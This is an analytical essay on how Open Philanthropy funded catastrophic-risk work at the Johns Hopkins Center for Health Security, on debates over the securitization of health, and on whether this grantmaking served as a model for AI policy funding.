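# Health-security framing in effective altruist biosecurity funding, and whether it became a model for AI policy

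## Health security, catastrophic risk and the funder

Health security is the policy field concerned with protecting populations from epidemics, bioterrorism and other acute health emergencies. People in the field work in health ministries, defence departments, universities and international bodies, mostly on disease surveillance, laboratories, stocks of drugs and vaccines, and plans for the first weeks of an outbreak. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the main funder in effective altruism (a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good), began paying the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and related groups to study worst-case biological events. It also funded work on AI policy, including, from 2019, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Because the same funder made both sets of grants and the Johns Hopkins grants began first,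 the biosecurity grants may have been the model for the AI grants. Judging whether they were requires some history of health security and an explanation of why Open Philanthropy cared about a part of the field that had drawn little attention.

### How disease became a security matter

States have long treated foreign disease as something to keep out. Akhavein, Sheel and Abimbola (2025), in *Health security*, trace this approach to the International Sanitary Conferences. France initiated the conferences in 1851, and they produced standard quarantine rules, largely to protect Europe from diseases its governments considered exotic. The modern field of health security took shape in the 1990s out of two separate concerns, new infections, most notably HIV/AIDS, and biological weapons.

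*Bioterrorism as a public health threat* (Henderson, 1998) linked the two subjects in its title. D. A. Henderson had directed the World Health Organization's smallpox eradication campaign from 1966 to 1977 and was a professor at Johns Hopkins by 1998. He had hesitated to write about biological terrorism for fear of giving people ideas, but did so once he was convinced that the likely perpetrators already had them. Iraq had confirmed in 1995 that it had filled bombs, rockets and aircraft spray tanks with anthrax and botulinum toxin. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway that same year, owned anthrax cultures and drone aircraft with spray tanks, and had sent members to Zaire to collect Ebola virus. At a former Soviet weapons laboratory that stored smallpox, a visitor in 1997 found a handful of guards who had not been paid for months.

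Henderson thought it next to impossible to intercept an attacker, so he expected the first sign of an attack to be sick people in emergency rooms, with infectious-disease doctors as the front line. To show the possible scale, he cited the 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia, where one pilgrim returning from Mecca started a chain of 175 smallpox cases, 35 of them fatal. The authorities vaccinated twenty million people and held about 10,000 in isolation. He concluded that preparing for an attack and preparing for new natural infections require the same things: surveillance, better laboratories and more trained epidemiologists. "The needs are convergent," he wrote. This is an early form of the argument from co-benefits, the ordinary, near-term gains from a measure that also reduces a rare catastrophic risk, such as when a city prepares for smallpox by buying better diagnostics that also help with other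 diseases.

Funding followed, slowly at first and then very quickly. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* (Elbe 2014) describes how Congress had the Clinton administration set up a national stockpile of medicines in 1999, with an initial $51 million. In autumn 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores in the United States. By 2008 the stockpile was worth $3.5 billion. Project BioShield, which began in 2004, set aside a further $5.6 billion to assure drug companies of a buyer for products with no ordinary market. Elbe puts total US government investment in civilian biodefense research since 2001 at about $79 billion.

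Diplomats meanwhile brought natural disease onto the security agenda. The UN Security Council took up HIV/AIDS in January 2000, and in July it passed Resolution 1308, which dealt mainly with the danger to peacekeeping missions. SARS, a new respiratory virus, spread across continents within weeks in 2002 and 2003. *From security to risk* (McInnes and Roemer-Mahler, 2017) points out that it made rich countries look vulnerable to an outbreak for the first time in several generations. In 2005 governments revised the International Health Regulations, the international rules on reporting and handling outbreaks. The drafters deliberately linked health to security, hoping to sustain political will while countries built a baseline of laboratories, surveillance and trained staff by July 2012. *Human security as biosecurity* (Albert, Baez and Rutland, 2021) cites the political scientist Sara Davies's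 finding that 110 of 195 states missed that target, more likely for lack of means than for lack of commitment.

The Global Health Security Agenda of 2014, a US-led initiative that had more than 50 member countries by 2017, aimed to build such capacity. The reasoning was that global health security is only as strong as its weakest link, so a rich country protects itself by paying for surveillance in a poor one. Labonté and Gagnon (2010) had already found this reasoning in the foreign-policy documents they reviewed in *Framing health and foreign policy*. Ebola broke out in west Africa as the Agenda was taking shape, and the Security Council called the epidemic a threat to international peace and security in Resolution 2177.

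By this time "health security" referred to several aims. *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* distinguishes three: protecting health, protecting trade, and preventing the spread and use of biological weapons. An official could support the programme for any one of these reasons without sharing the others, which helped build a broad coalition but left the concept vague.

### The dispute over securitized health

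Scholars have argued for two decades over whether any of this was wise. Much of the argument concerns framing, or how a problem is defined and described to an audience, which affects who takes it up and what solutions they consider. Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School set out in 1998, describes one kind of framing. Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something, usually the state. If the audience accepts the claim, it tolerates measures it would otherwise refuse, such as closed borders, compulsory quarantine or soldiers on the streets. According to the theory, this can happen even when the threat isn't real, as long as the audience believes it is.

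Elbe's earlier article, *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), described treating AIDS as a security issue as a dilemma. Security language could win AIDS programmes more attention and money, but it could also move the response away from civil society and towards military and intelligence bodies with the power to override patients' civil liberties. Kirk and McDonald (2021), in *The Politics of Exceptionalism*, find the same worries across the literature: that emergency powers can outlast the emergency, that leaders decide with less debate and scrutiny, and that talk of an enemy tends to settle on the sick or on foreigners.

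Wenham (2019), in *The oversecuritization of global health*, added that the success of security framing was weakening it. Advocates had by then tried to claim security status for climate change, Brexit and salty school lunches, and she feared that audiences who had heard too many such warnings would ignore one about a fast-spreading, unknown pathogen. She also argued that security rhetoric was leading to military deployments. Foreign armies went to west Africa during the Ebola epidemic, and Brazil later deployed 60 per cent of its armed forces, as a first resort, against the mosquito that carries Zika. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, armed groups attacked Ebola treatment units and staff, and the virus spread while responders could not trace contacts. Wenham says only that militarized health work was "perhaps" a cause of such violence, and her caution is right, because armed groups were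 already fighting in the disputed territory where the Ebola response was operating.

*How health securitisation shapes health system priorities* (Akhavein, Sheel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 publications and repeatedly found that security framing brings in money, but that the money pulls staff, laboratories and data collection away from other health needs and towards a few outbreak diseases. It also found that coercive responses leave communities with less trust in health workers. In one comparison it cites, low-income countries with a heavy burden of HIV/AIDS received 200 times as much disease-specific spending in 2013 as a low-income country with a heavy burden of non-communicable disease. That gap can't be attributed to security framing alone, because HIV is contagious and usually fatal if untreated, and activists fought for its funding on grounds unrelated to military concerns.

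Defenders answer that the threat is real. Albert and colleagues cite an estimate that infectious disease accounts for 34 per cent of deaths worldwide, against 0.64 per cent for war and terrorism. They also argue that COVID-19 was a security threat even in the traditional sense, because it weakened economies, strained military readiness and gave rival states opportunities. The mortality comparison is a good argument for caring about infectious disease but a weaker one for health security as practised, since most of those deaths come from familiar infections that security programmes tend to overlook.

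The practical defence seems to me the stronger of the two, and the critics partly accept it. Akhavein, Sheel and Abimbola acknowledge that recipient countries benefited from the funds that security framing raised, and Wenham reports a broad perception that the military was pivotal in ending the west African epidemic. Selgelid and Enemark, in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, discuss a compromise that reserves the security label for rapidly spreading pathogens. This would preserve the label's force but exclude a slow epidemic like HIV.

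There is also some evidence that both sides overrate the word. Kirk and McDonald started with the lockdowns and border closures of March 2020 in Britain, Australia and New Zealand and traced how each prime minister had justified them. The measures were similar but the justifications varied a good deal, and New Zealand's case suggested that a government could take extreme steps without relying on security language at all. Three countries over two weeks is a small sample, and a lockdown during a pandemic is easier to justify than a preparedness budget in a year without one. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that a frame caused whatever happened after somebody used it.

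### Open Philanthropy and the worst case

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the married couple Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana (GiveWell 2017). It became an independent organization in June 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported having helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. Other donors contributed over $100 million in 2024, but for most of the period relevant here the money came from Tuna and Moskovitz.

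The organization chooses causes by three criteria: importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how far additional money would help). Its interest in catastrophe comes from applying the importance criterion to events that have never happened, not from a separate criterion.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year had a 1 in 8,000 chance of a pandemic that killed all eight billion people alive. The expected toll would be a million deaths a year, about the number that Coefficient Giving attributes to lead poisoning. Measured by expected deaths, the two problems would be equally serious, even though lead kills people every year and the pandemic would almost certainly not occur in a given person's lifetime. Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that the interests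 of people who will live in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so on that view the pandemic is a far more serious problem than lead. This is why the funder pays special attention to global catastrophic risks, those that could affect humanity as a whole or radically change the course of civilization. The Johns Hopkins center published a working definition of global catastrophic biological risks in 2017.

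The 1 in 8,000 figure is the weak point, because nobody can measure such a number. Coefficient Giving concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants is less informative for goals such as reducing the chance of catastrophic bioterrorism, and that its staff rely more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison in those cases. It applies worst-case reasoning to only part of its giving. Its global health grants go to measures with a track record, and it credits them with saving over 100,000 lives.

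Epidemiologists usually define risk as the statistical likelihood of catching or dying from a disease, which they estimate from observed cases. Ranking diseases by that standard puts common causes of death first. Pandemic policy had begun to move away from it before effective altruists became involved. McInnes and Roemer-Mahler describe a shift from asking how probable an event is to asking how bad it could be, and they note that the World Economic Forum's annual risk reports had placed pandemics among the top five global risks for impact but never for likelihood. Bill Gates likewise argued for preparing against bioterrorism and pandemics "even though we can't compute the odds".

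Open Philanthropy found a field whose members already took unlikely disasters seriously, though seldom the most extreme ones. Officials worried about Ebola because it was frightening and could destabilize a region, even though experience showed they could contain it without a vaccine. A funder worried about civilization would care about such an epidemic mostly as a sign of how badly a far worse one would go. Good Ventures wrote in its record of a three-year, $16 million grant to the Johns Hopkins center that little recent biosecurity work had focused explicitly on global catastrophic risks, and that independent policy research in the field was scarce. The grant came to a little over $5 million a year, while Elbe's total for federal biodefense research works out to something like $6 billion a year, more than a thousand times as much. A private funder spending so much less could hope to redirect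 some of the field's attention but could hardly claim to have built the field.

### What "carried over" could mean

The claim that this approach carried over to AI policy could mean that people at Open Philanthropy looked at the health-security grants and set out to do the same for AI. Evidence for that would be grant write-ups, blog posts or interviews that name biosecurity as the model. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, the most direct statement of the funder's thinking, instead opens with the dismantling of Soviet nuclear weapons as an example of what technology governance can achieve. The post is about transformative AI, the funder's term for AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution, and it places that work in the same longtermist reasoning that makes extreme pandemics a priority. This shows a shared motive, but not that the funder took its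 method from biosecurity.

The claim that biosecurity funding became a model for AI policy could also mean that the AI grants resemble the biosecurity ones, whether or not anybody intended it. Open Philanthropy applies the same three criteria to housing and lead paint as to pandemics, so any two of its programmes will look alike in some respects. The comparison should therefore rest on features particular to the health-security case. These are whether the funder placed an unusual worry inside an established policy field, with staff whom officials already trusted, and whether grantees justified their work by its co-benefits to audiences who found the worst case far-fetched. In AI policy, the established field open to funders has mostly been a different one, with a national-security framing that presents problems as matters of defence, intelligence and competition between states.

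The claim could also be that the biosecurity grants changed what governments did, and that the AI grants did so in the same way. This version is the hardest to establish. Governments sometimes adopt a think tank's recommendation when they would have done the same thing anyway. The catastrophe the work is meant to prevent has not happened in either field, but that is what one would expect even if the grants had done nothing.

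Each AI case raises separate questions about whether the funder meant to copy the biosecurity grants, whether the AI grants resemble them, and whether the AI grants succeeded. A funder may deliberately copy a method that then fails, or succeed with a similar method it arrived at by accident. The biosecurity grants have to be examined first because they are the supposed model.

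## The grants to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security

### A center with four names

D. A. Henderson founded the center at Johns Hopkins in 1998, the year he published his article on bioterrorism, and called it the Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies. The word "civilian" distinguished its work from armies' long-standing efforts to protect their troops from germ weapons. According to the center's *Our History*, it was the first organization outside government to study how vulnerable the American public was to biological weapons. Its experts wrote guides to managing the six main diseases associated with such weapons. *Johns Hopkins biodefense experts head in new direction* (CIDRAP News, 2003) reported that the center also lobbied for more federal biodefense money.

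In September 2003 the center's leaders, Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, announced they were moving to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a hospital group. A Johns Hopkins spokesman told CIDRAP News that all four full-time faculty members and 16 administrative staff were leaving. UPMC had made an unsolicited offer with an endowment, and the leaders wanted to at least double the center's size and work directly with hospitals. UPMC advertised the arrival of Henderson, who had been President George W. Bush's chief bioterrorism adviser from 2001 to 2003.

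After the move, the center took its second name, the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC. "Biosecurity" fit natural epidemics better than "biodefense" did, but the center still justified its work as defence. Its *Annual Report 2011-2012* (2012) described the center's mission as strengthening US national security and resilience by reducing the dangers of epidemics, biological threats, nuclear disasters and other destabilizing events.

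The center became the UPMC Center for Health Security on 30 April 2013, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Center for Biosecurity of UPMC changes name* (2013). Inglesby, by then the director, explained in the center's *Annual Report 2012-2013* (2013) that the staff had begun with biological threats but now also worked on new influenza strains, natural disasters, vulnerable infrastructure and contaminated food. His examples from the previous year included ricin in a letter to President Obama and listeria in cantaloupe. The new mission was to protect people's health from the consequences of epidemics and disasters, and the statement no longer gave national security as the goal. The center's journal, *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, became *Health Security* in February 2015. PR Newswire's *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism Is Now Health Security* (2015) gave the same reason, that the field had broadened.

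The center still had defence funding when it dropped the defence vocabulary. In the year of the change, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction, commissioned the center's work on rapid diagnostic tests, antibody drugs and a disease-surveillance tool. The term "health security" suited an organization with clients in both public health and defence. When the United States launched the Global Health Security Agenda, the Center for Health Security (2014) praised it for connecting public health with security.

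In January 2017 the center returned to Johns Hopkins after 13 years with UPMC, as the local news site Baltimore Fishbowl reported, and became the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It had used the term "health security" for more than three years before receiving anything from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy adopted a frame that other people had built for their own reasons, so evidence of its influence has to come from what the center did within that frame.

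### The grant of January 2017

Open Philanthropy first funded the center in October 2016, giving $2,744,000 over three years to the center's fellowship for early-career biosecurity professionals. The Defense Department had paid for the fellowship's first five years and was not planning to renew. According to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2016), the reasons were unrelated to the programme's quality. Jaime Yassif, the program officer behind the grant, had been a fellow in 2012.

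The main grant, $16 million over three years, came three months later and was the funder's largest in biosecurity to that date. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains that the money was meant to help fill a "two-part gap", the shortage of work on global catastrophic risks and of independent policy research and advocacy in biosecurity. Open Philanthropy regarded the center as the leading American think tank in the area but thought its reliance on government contracts was holding it back. Senior staff spent much of their time raising money and managing grants, and an organization that depends on federal contracts may hesitate to criticize federal policy. Most of the grant was therefore unrestricted.

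The write-up includes a rough annual budget. About $1.5 million would buy staff time, so that people could stop taking on projects they considered less important. Between $1 million and $1.3 million would pay for new staff, including a communications director and a grants manager. Another $1.2 million to $1.5 million would cover direct project costs, and $1.3 million would partly replace the unrestricted funds that UPMC had provided. These items total $5 million to $5.6 million, which fits a grant of $5.3 million a year. The funder expected the center's annual budget to rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million.

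The budget would thus grow by about $2.7 million a year, only half of what the funder was paying. The other half replaced income that the center had lost with the move or would now turn down. This was part of the purpose, since the funder wanted the center to be able to refuse work, but it means that much less than the full $16 million went to new activity.

The center planned to spend about one-third of its total funding and staff time on projects related to global catastrophic risks (GCRs) and two-thirds on general health security and public health preparedness. On a budget of $8 million, that is about $2.7 million a year for GCRs, which equals the expected growth in the budget, and $5.3 million for everything else, which equals the entire budget before the grant. In effect, the center could keep its ordinary programme at its old size and add a GCR programme. This division between old and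 new work is only approximate, because the figures were estimates and the center had already done some relevant work, such as a 2015 paper by Inglesby and the microbiologist David Relman on bioterrorism and pathogens with pandemic potential. If the one-third had applied only to the grant, GCR work would have received about $1.8 million a year.

The same figures cast some doubt on the claim about independence, because one private funder would be supplying $5.3 million of the center's $8 million income, or two-thirds. That funder also planned to comment on which projects should come first. Unrestricted money with advice attached probably constrains a research group less than a contract with fixed deliverables, and a private donor has no agency policy to protect. Still, the center had replaced much of its dependence on government with dependence on Open Philanthropy. The center's *2018 Annual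 Report* (2018) lists other sponsors, including the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Gates Foundation.

### Why two-thirds could go to ordinary preparedness

A funder interested mainly in global catastrophes needed a reason to let most of the center's money go elsewhere. Open Philanthropy gave one, which can be set out as follows:

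1. Many of the systems needed to prevent a global catastrophe are the ones needed to manage smaller outbreaks: disease surveillance, distribution of vaccines and drugs, and arrangements for mobilizing medical teams.
2. An important way to prevent a catastrophe is to intervene early, before an epidemic grows into a global pandemic, and these systems are critical for that.
3. The center's general work improves these systems.
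4. Much of the general work is therefore relevant to GCRs and necessary for managing them, so the split is reasonable.

Open Philanthropy stated its premises about shared systems and early intervention. It did not state that the center's work improves those systems, although the argument fails without that premise. It was extending Henderson's 1998 co-benefits argument from ordinary outbreaks to the worst imaginable ones.

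The idea that the same systems handle both mild and severe outbreaks is well supported for the milder ones. In a February 2018 newspaper article, Jennifer Nuzzo and Tara Kirk Sell, two of the center's scholars, pointed out that seasonal influenza was straining American hospitals that winter, even though it comes every year and doctors have drugs and decades of research to draw on. A health system that struggles with influenza is unlikely to cope with something worse.

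The overlap shrinks as the event gets bigger. Eric Toner, another of the center's scholars, led a study for the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation that came out the same month. He and his colleagues found the US health sector reasonably well prepared for small events such as tornadoes and local outbreaks, less so for hurricanes and bombings, and poorly prepared for severe pandemics. They attributed the gaps to a lack of strategies beyond the traditional "all-hazards" approach, which uses one general plan for every emergency. Another project provides an example. Federal guidance and funding for dispensing medicine in an emergency had focused on pills, such as antibiotics after an anthrax attack. Vaccinating a whole city requires trained people and different supplies, so a health department could follow the federal model and still be unready for a new virus.

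Inglesby and Toner defended the premise about early intervention in the *Washington Post* in September 2018. Writing about a pandemic exercise the center had run that May, they argued that only a global public health system able to detect an outbreak quickly and respond vigorously could have averted the catastrophe in the scenario. But the center's own *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens* (Adalja, Watson and colleagues, 2018) noted that in simulated outbreaks the timing of contagion can decide whether control is possible at all. People who spread a disease only when they are visibly ill can be found and isolated. Smallpox, the only human disease to have been eradicated, spread this way. Influenza spreads before symptoms appear, so it can't be controlled in the same way. The traits that make a pathogen a candidate for global catastrophe therefore also make early containment likely to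 fail.

This weakens the argument but does not refute it. Surveillance that cannot stop a virus can still give vaccine makers several more weeks, and the same distribution network will have to deliver whatever they produce. The funder claimed only that general work was relevant and necessary, not sufficient, and on that reading the premises about shared systems and early intervention hold up reasonably well.

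The implicit premise has the least support. Open Philanthropy thought that the center had strongly influenced policy in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but saw less clear evidence of influence in recent years. It attributed this to tight funding, dependence on government contracts and declining interest from officials, and expected more money to solve the first two problems. The relevance of the center's general work also varied by project. The center had recently studied outbreaks of foodborne disease and the evacuation of New York hospitals during Hurricane Sandy. Detecting contaminated food faster might improve skills that matter in a pandemic, but the connection to a civilization-threatening event is weak.

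Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't explain why the proportion should be one to two. A separate GCR programme would be unnecessary if it overlapped completely with the general work, and the general work would be a poor use of this funder's money if there were no overlap. The proportion came from the center's own plans. The "two-part gap" is a further justification that doesn't depend on overlap, since the funder also wanted more independent research and advocacy in biosecurity generally. There was probably also a practical reason, though the write-up doesn't mention it. Officials listened to the center because of its ordinary work, and they might have stopped if it had talked only about the end of civilization.

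Open Philanthropy acknowledged that global catastrophic risks had been a lower priority for the center than for itself, and that the center might choose different projects than Open Philanthropy would ideally like. It was "not particularly concerned", because the two planned to choose priority projects together. It had not exhaustively reviewed the center's publications or policy record, and its good opinion drew heavily on Yassif's. The center's staff also read the page before it was published, which is a reason to discount the praise a little and to take the reservations seriously.

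Another admission was that some work on GCRs might be controversial. The write-up doesn't elaborate, but one source of controversy came up at an effective altruism conference the following year. Crystal Watson, a senior scholar at the center, spoke there about its work, and an audience member asked whether it was risky to bring experts together to think through such catastrophes. According to the transcript, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2018), Watson conceded that people outside government cannot classify what they find, but said that her colleagues took care not to produce a recipe.

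The center described the same grant somewhat differently. Its press release, *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security* (2017), uses the phrase "global catastrophic risks" only to describe the funder's interests. Elsewhere the center mentioned health security and public health preparedness first, and then "the most serious global biological risks". Inglesby called the subject "biosecurity and global biological risk". The difference is small and a press release is weak evidence, but the wording fits the funder's impression that the center ranked global catastrophic risks lower.

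### The later grants

| Award | Amount over three years | Per year | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | $2,744,000 | $0.9 million | Fellowship for early-career professionals |
| January 2017 | $16,000,000 | $5.3 million | General operating support; health security and public health preparedness; an initiative on GCRs posed by pandemic pathogens |
| September 2019 | $20,192,755 | $6.7 million | Biosecurity; GCRs posed by pathogens; other work related to the center's mission; the fellowship |
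| 2023 | $10,000,000 | $3.3 million | Biosecurity; reducing GCRs posed by pandemics |

The 2019 grant has two published amounts. Good Ventures' *CHS* (2019) lists $19.5 million, the sum at the time of the award. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019) lists $20,192,755 and notes that the amount changed in July 2022, shortly before the three-year grant ended. The later figure is the better total because it includes the additional $692,755.

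The renewal was about 8 per cent larger than the two earlier awards combined, or 4 per cent at its original amount. Those awards came to $18.7 million, made up of the $16 million of 2017 and a separate grant for the fellowship, which the renewal also covered. Andrew Snyder-Beattie had by then replaced Yassif as the grant investigator. Open Philanthropy's 2023 award halved the annual rate. The cut might reflect lower confidence in the center, or the center might have found money elsewhere after COVID-19, and the amounts alone don't show which.

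All three general grants were titled "Biosecurity, Global Health Security, and Global Catastrophic Risks", but their descriptions changed. The 2017 description covered the center's work on health security and public health preparedness, with one initiative on global catastrophic risks (GCRs). The 2019 description listed both biosecurity and GCRs as main purposes and replaced public health preparedness with "other work related to CHS's mission". The 2023 description listed only biosecurity and GCRs. Neither later description includes the one-third and two-thirds split. Open Philanthropy explained the 2017 grant at length and the later ones in a few sentences, so some of the change may be due to brevity. Still, both changes moved the descriptions closer to the funder's own priorities.

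The center also received several smaller grants. Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* reproduces a record of $127,600 for a biosecurity fellowship and panel at a 2018 synthetic biology conference. Another $381,220 went to the center's Health Security Scholars program, which pays early-career professionals to work on health security policy, and Open Philanthropy (2024) added $86,981. The grants named here total about $49.5 million. The true total is probably a little over $50 million, because EA Forum's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* gave a figure of more than $40 million in May 2022, about a million more than these records show for that date. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has also recommended the center to donors concerned with the long-term future.

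### What the catastrophic-risk money produced

The center reported that its staff grew by 26 per cent in 2018 and that it had 34 projects under way or pending. Catastrophic biological risk was one of its ten priority areas, but it was the explicit subject of three of the seven projects the center described at greatest length that year. That share is close to the planned one-third, though space in an annual report is a poor measure of spending.

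The work began with the 2017 working definition and a study of how to talk about such risks. Gigi Gronvall gave fictional scenarios to 18 small teams of practising scientists to learn how people might misuse biology and where prevention would do the most good. Caitlin Rivers worked on "outbreak science", which aimed to give officials access to epidemic modelling during outbreaks. Other staff planned for a pandemic so severe that essential workers would be dead or ill, and volunteers who had recovered and were immune would deliver groceries and carry laboratory samples.

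The two technical reports of 2018 show most clearly what the grants funded. Open Philanthropy fully funded the May report on pandemic pathogens, in which Adalja and colleagues asked what traits a naturally occurring microbe would need to cause a global catastrophe. Governments had mostly prepared from lists of past biological weapons and recent outbreaks, which cannot include microbes nobody has encountered. The team searched the literature without favouring any type of organism, interviewed more than 120 experts, and tested its preliminary findings at a meeting in Baltimore in November 2017.

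The team concluded that such a microbe would spread efficiently between people through the air, kill an appreciable share of those it infected, evade the immune system, and meet a population with no prior immunity and no effective drug or vaccine. It would be more dangerous still if it spread before symptoms appeared or through mild cases. Much of the team's reasoning concerns how easily people can interrupt each route of transmission. Gloves and gowns stop diseases carried in blood, and basic sanitation stops cholera, but airborne spread is harder to stop because everyone has to breathe. Insects usually carry disease only where they can live, although the *Aedes* mosquitoes that spread dengue and Zika already reach about half the world's population.

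The team considered viruses the most likely culprits because they mutate readily and because doctors have no broad-spectrum antiviral comparable to a broad-spectrum antibiotic. It was most concerned about viruses with RNA genes, which mutate faster than DNA viruses. The report recommended tracking respiratory RNA viruses other than influenza, such as parainfluenza, coronaviruses and respiratory syncytial virus, which lacked dedicated surveillance. It also recommended more work on antivirals and vaccines against RNA viruses, special review of experiments that could make them more dangerous, and routine laboratory diagnosis of unexplained pneumonia and sepsis at selected hospitals around the world. The team thought this last measure might do more for preparedness, per dollar, than the large projects then under way to catalogue the world's viruses.

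The report listed coronaviruses with two other groups about a year and a half before COVID-19 appeared. SARS and a related virus, MERS, had already made coronaviruses an obvious concern, so this was not a forecast. The report's argument from traits was more useful because it directs attention to a class of viruses without requiring anyone to guess the next one. The evidence consists of expert judgement and a small number of historical pandemics, so nobody can say how reliable the method is. The study also covered only naturally occurring microbes, whereas engineered pathogens are a large part of what worries people about extreme biological risk.

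Many of the recommendations came from studying catastrophes but would also help ordinary patients. RSV and influenza make people ill every winter, and a hospital that identifies the cause of a pneumonia can treat it better. Open Philanthropy had made a related argument, that ordinary preparedness helps against catastrophes.

The October report, which Open Philanthropy also funded, was more speculative. Watson said her team was looking for the next invention like the bifurcated needle, a two-pronged tool that held a drop of smallpox vaccine and was simple enough for tens of thousands of people to learn to use during the eradication campaign. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security report highlights 15 emerging technologies* (2018) describes how the team reviewed the literature, interviewed more than 50 experts and chose 15 technologies in five groups: detection,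 diagnostics, manufacturing, distribution and medical care. They ranged from portable ventilators and vaccine patches to self-amplifying mRNA vaccines and vaccines that would spread from person to person. The team adapted a set of questions that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, uses to judge proposals, and rated each technology for readiness, likely impact on catastrophic risk, and cost.

The team undertook the exercise because technologies for controlling epidemics have no lucrative market and so lag behind. It recommended a consortium in which developers, health officials and policymakers would work on solutions together. The report also limits the argument for shared systems. It describes traditional outbreak response as critically important but says it could be too slow or too limited to keep an event from becoming severe, and that new technology should supplement it. The case for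 a separate GCR share rests on the judgement that traditional response may not be enough.

### Evidence of influence on policy

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says a 2001 smallpox exercise was highly influential in the government's decision to buy a national vaccine stockpile. It also says its analysis helped to inform the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, the main US law on health emergencies, and that it helped drive the debate that led to a pause in federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. These are the center's own claims, and phrases such as "helped to inform" are hard to test. All of these events happened before Open Philanthropy began funding the center. Open Philanthropy thought the early successes were partly due to the government's alarm after the 2001 attacks, which leaves open how much the center could achieve with a government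 that wasn't alarmed.

The best evidence from the grant period concerns the renewal of the 2006 law, many of whose provisions were due to expire in 2018. A Senate committee invited Inglesby to testify early that year. He asked for stronger hospital preparedness, better detection of threats by public health agencies, faster development of drugs and vaccines, money for the Global Health Security Agenda, and recognition of the threats that could emerge from biological research. Most of these requests concerned general health security. In June Representative Greg Walden told a House hearing about the center's May exercise, in which a simulated pandemic killed 150 million people, and concluded that the country had to do more to prepare. Representative Susan Brooks had taken part in the exercise. At about this time Watson told her audience that the center had an indication the exercise "may be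 influencing some legislation" in the House.

Her caution was justified, because Congress would have had to deal with the expiring provisions whatever the center did, and Walden had a bill to promote. But his speech does show that the worst case had reached a legislator who could act on it. He used a catastrophe on a scale few health officials planned for to argue for renewing an all-hazards law.

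## How the center defined catastrophic biological risk and studied how to talk about it

Open Philanthropy's grants committed the center to work on global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs) before the phrase had an agreed meaning. The center proposed a definition in its journal, *Health Security*, in the summer of 2017. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Schoch-Spana, Cicero, Adalja and ten colleagues, 2017) was the main article, and ten commentaries by people outside the center appeared with it. In 2019 the center published a study of how to persuade people that such risks deserve attention. Together, these publications come close to a written statement of method that a funder of AI policy could have copied.

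### A definition without a death toll

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition* (2017) reproduces the definition in full. It has four parts:

- A biological agent causes the event. The agent may emerge from nature, someone may create and release it on purpose, or it may escape from a laboratory that engineered it.
- The event could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster".
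- Governments, international bodies and private companies could not control the disaster even by working together.
- If nobody checked it, the event would cause great suffering, loss of life and lasting damage to governments, relations between states, economies, social stability or global security.

The definition covers threats of any origin, so a flu strain from a pig farm and a weapon from a state laboratory belong to the same category. Because it says "could", a threat can qualify before it has hurt anyone. Its list of damage is joined by "or", so lasting harm to economies would be enough without harm to governments. The definition doesn't set a minimum number of deaths, although people who use the term usually have one in mind. *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* (Manheim 2018) gives a range of tens to hundreds of millions.

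The condition about control makes the category depend on how well the world can respond, so the same virus might qualify when health services are weak but not when they are strong. Palmer, Tiu and colleagues drew this conclusion in *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a commentary from Stanford University. They thought that fragile public health systems could turn otherwise manageable outbreaks into global catastrophes. Ordinary preparedness is therefore relevant to the definition, which suited a center that planned to devote two-thirds of its effort to it.

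Palmer and colleagues also noticed that the center "stops short of decisively classifying" past or possible future events. The table below applies the conditions to four cases.

| Case | Sudden | Extraordinary and widespread | Beyond collective control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fits, if the damage lasted |
| West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 | Yes | Extraordinary, but regional | No | Does not fit |
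| HIV/AIDS | No | Yes | For many years | Fails only on "sudden" |
| Engineered pathogen | Probably | Possibly | Possibly | Depends on a forecast |

The 1918 pandemic is the easiest case, and Simonsen and Viboud, in *Pandemics, Severity, and Context*, call it the most recent global event that meets the definition. It killed more than 50 million people, but whether it did lasting damage is in doubt because states and economies recovered. In EA Global's *Open Philanthropy Project biosecurity update* (2018), an Open Philanthropy program officer said the funder used the term for risks that could "derail or destroy human civilization in the long-term". The 1918 pandemic did neither, so it probably meets the center's definition but not the funder's.

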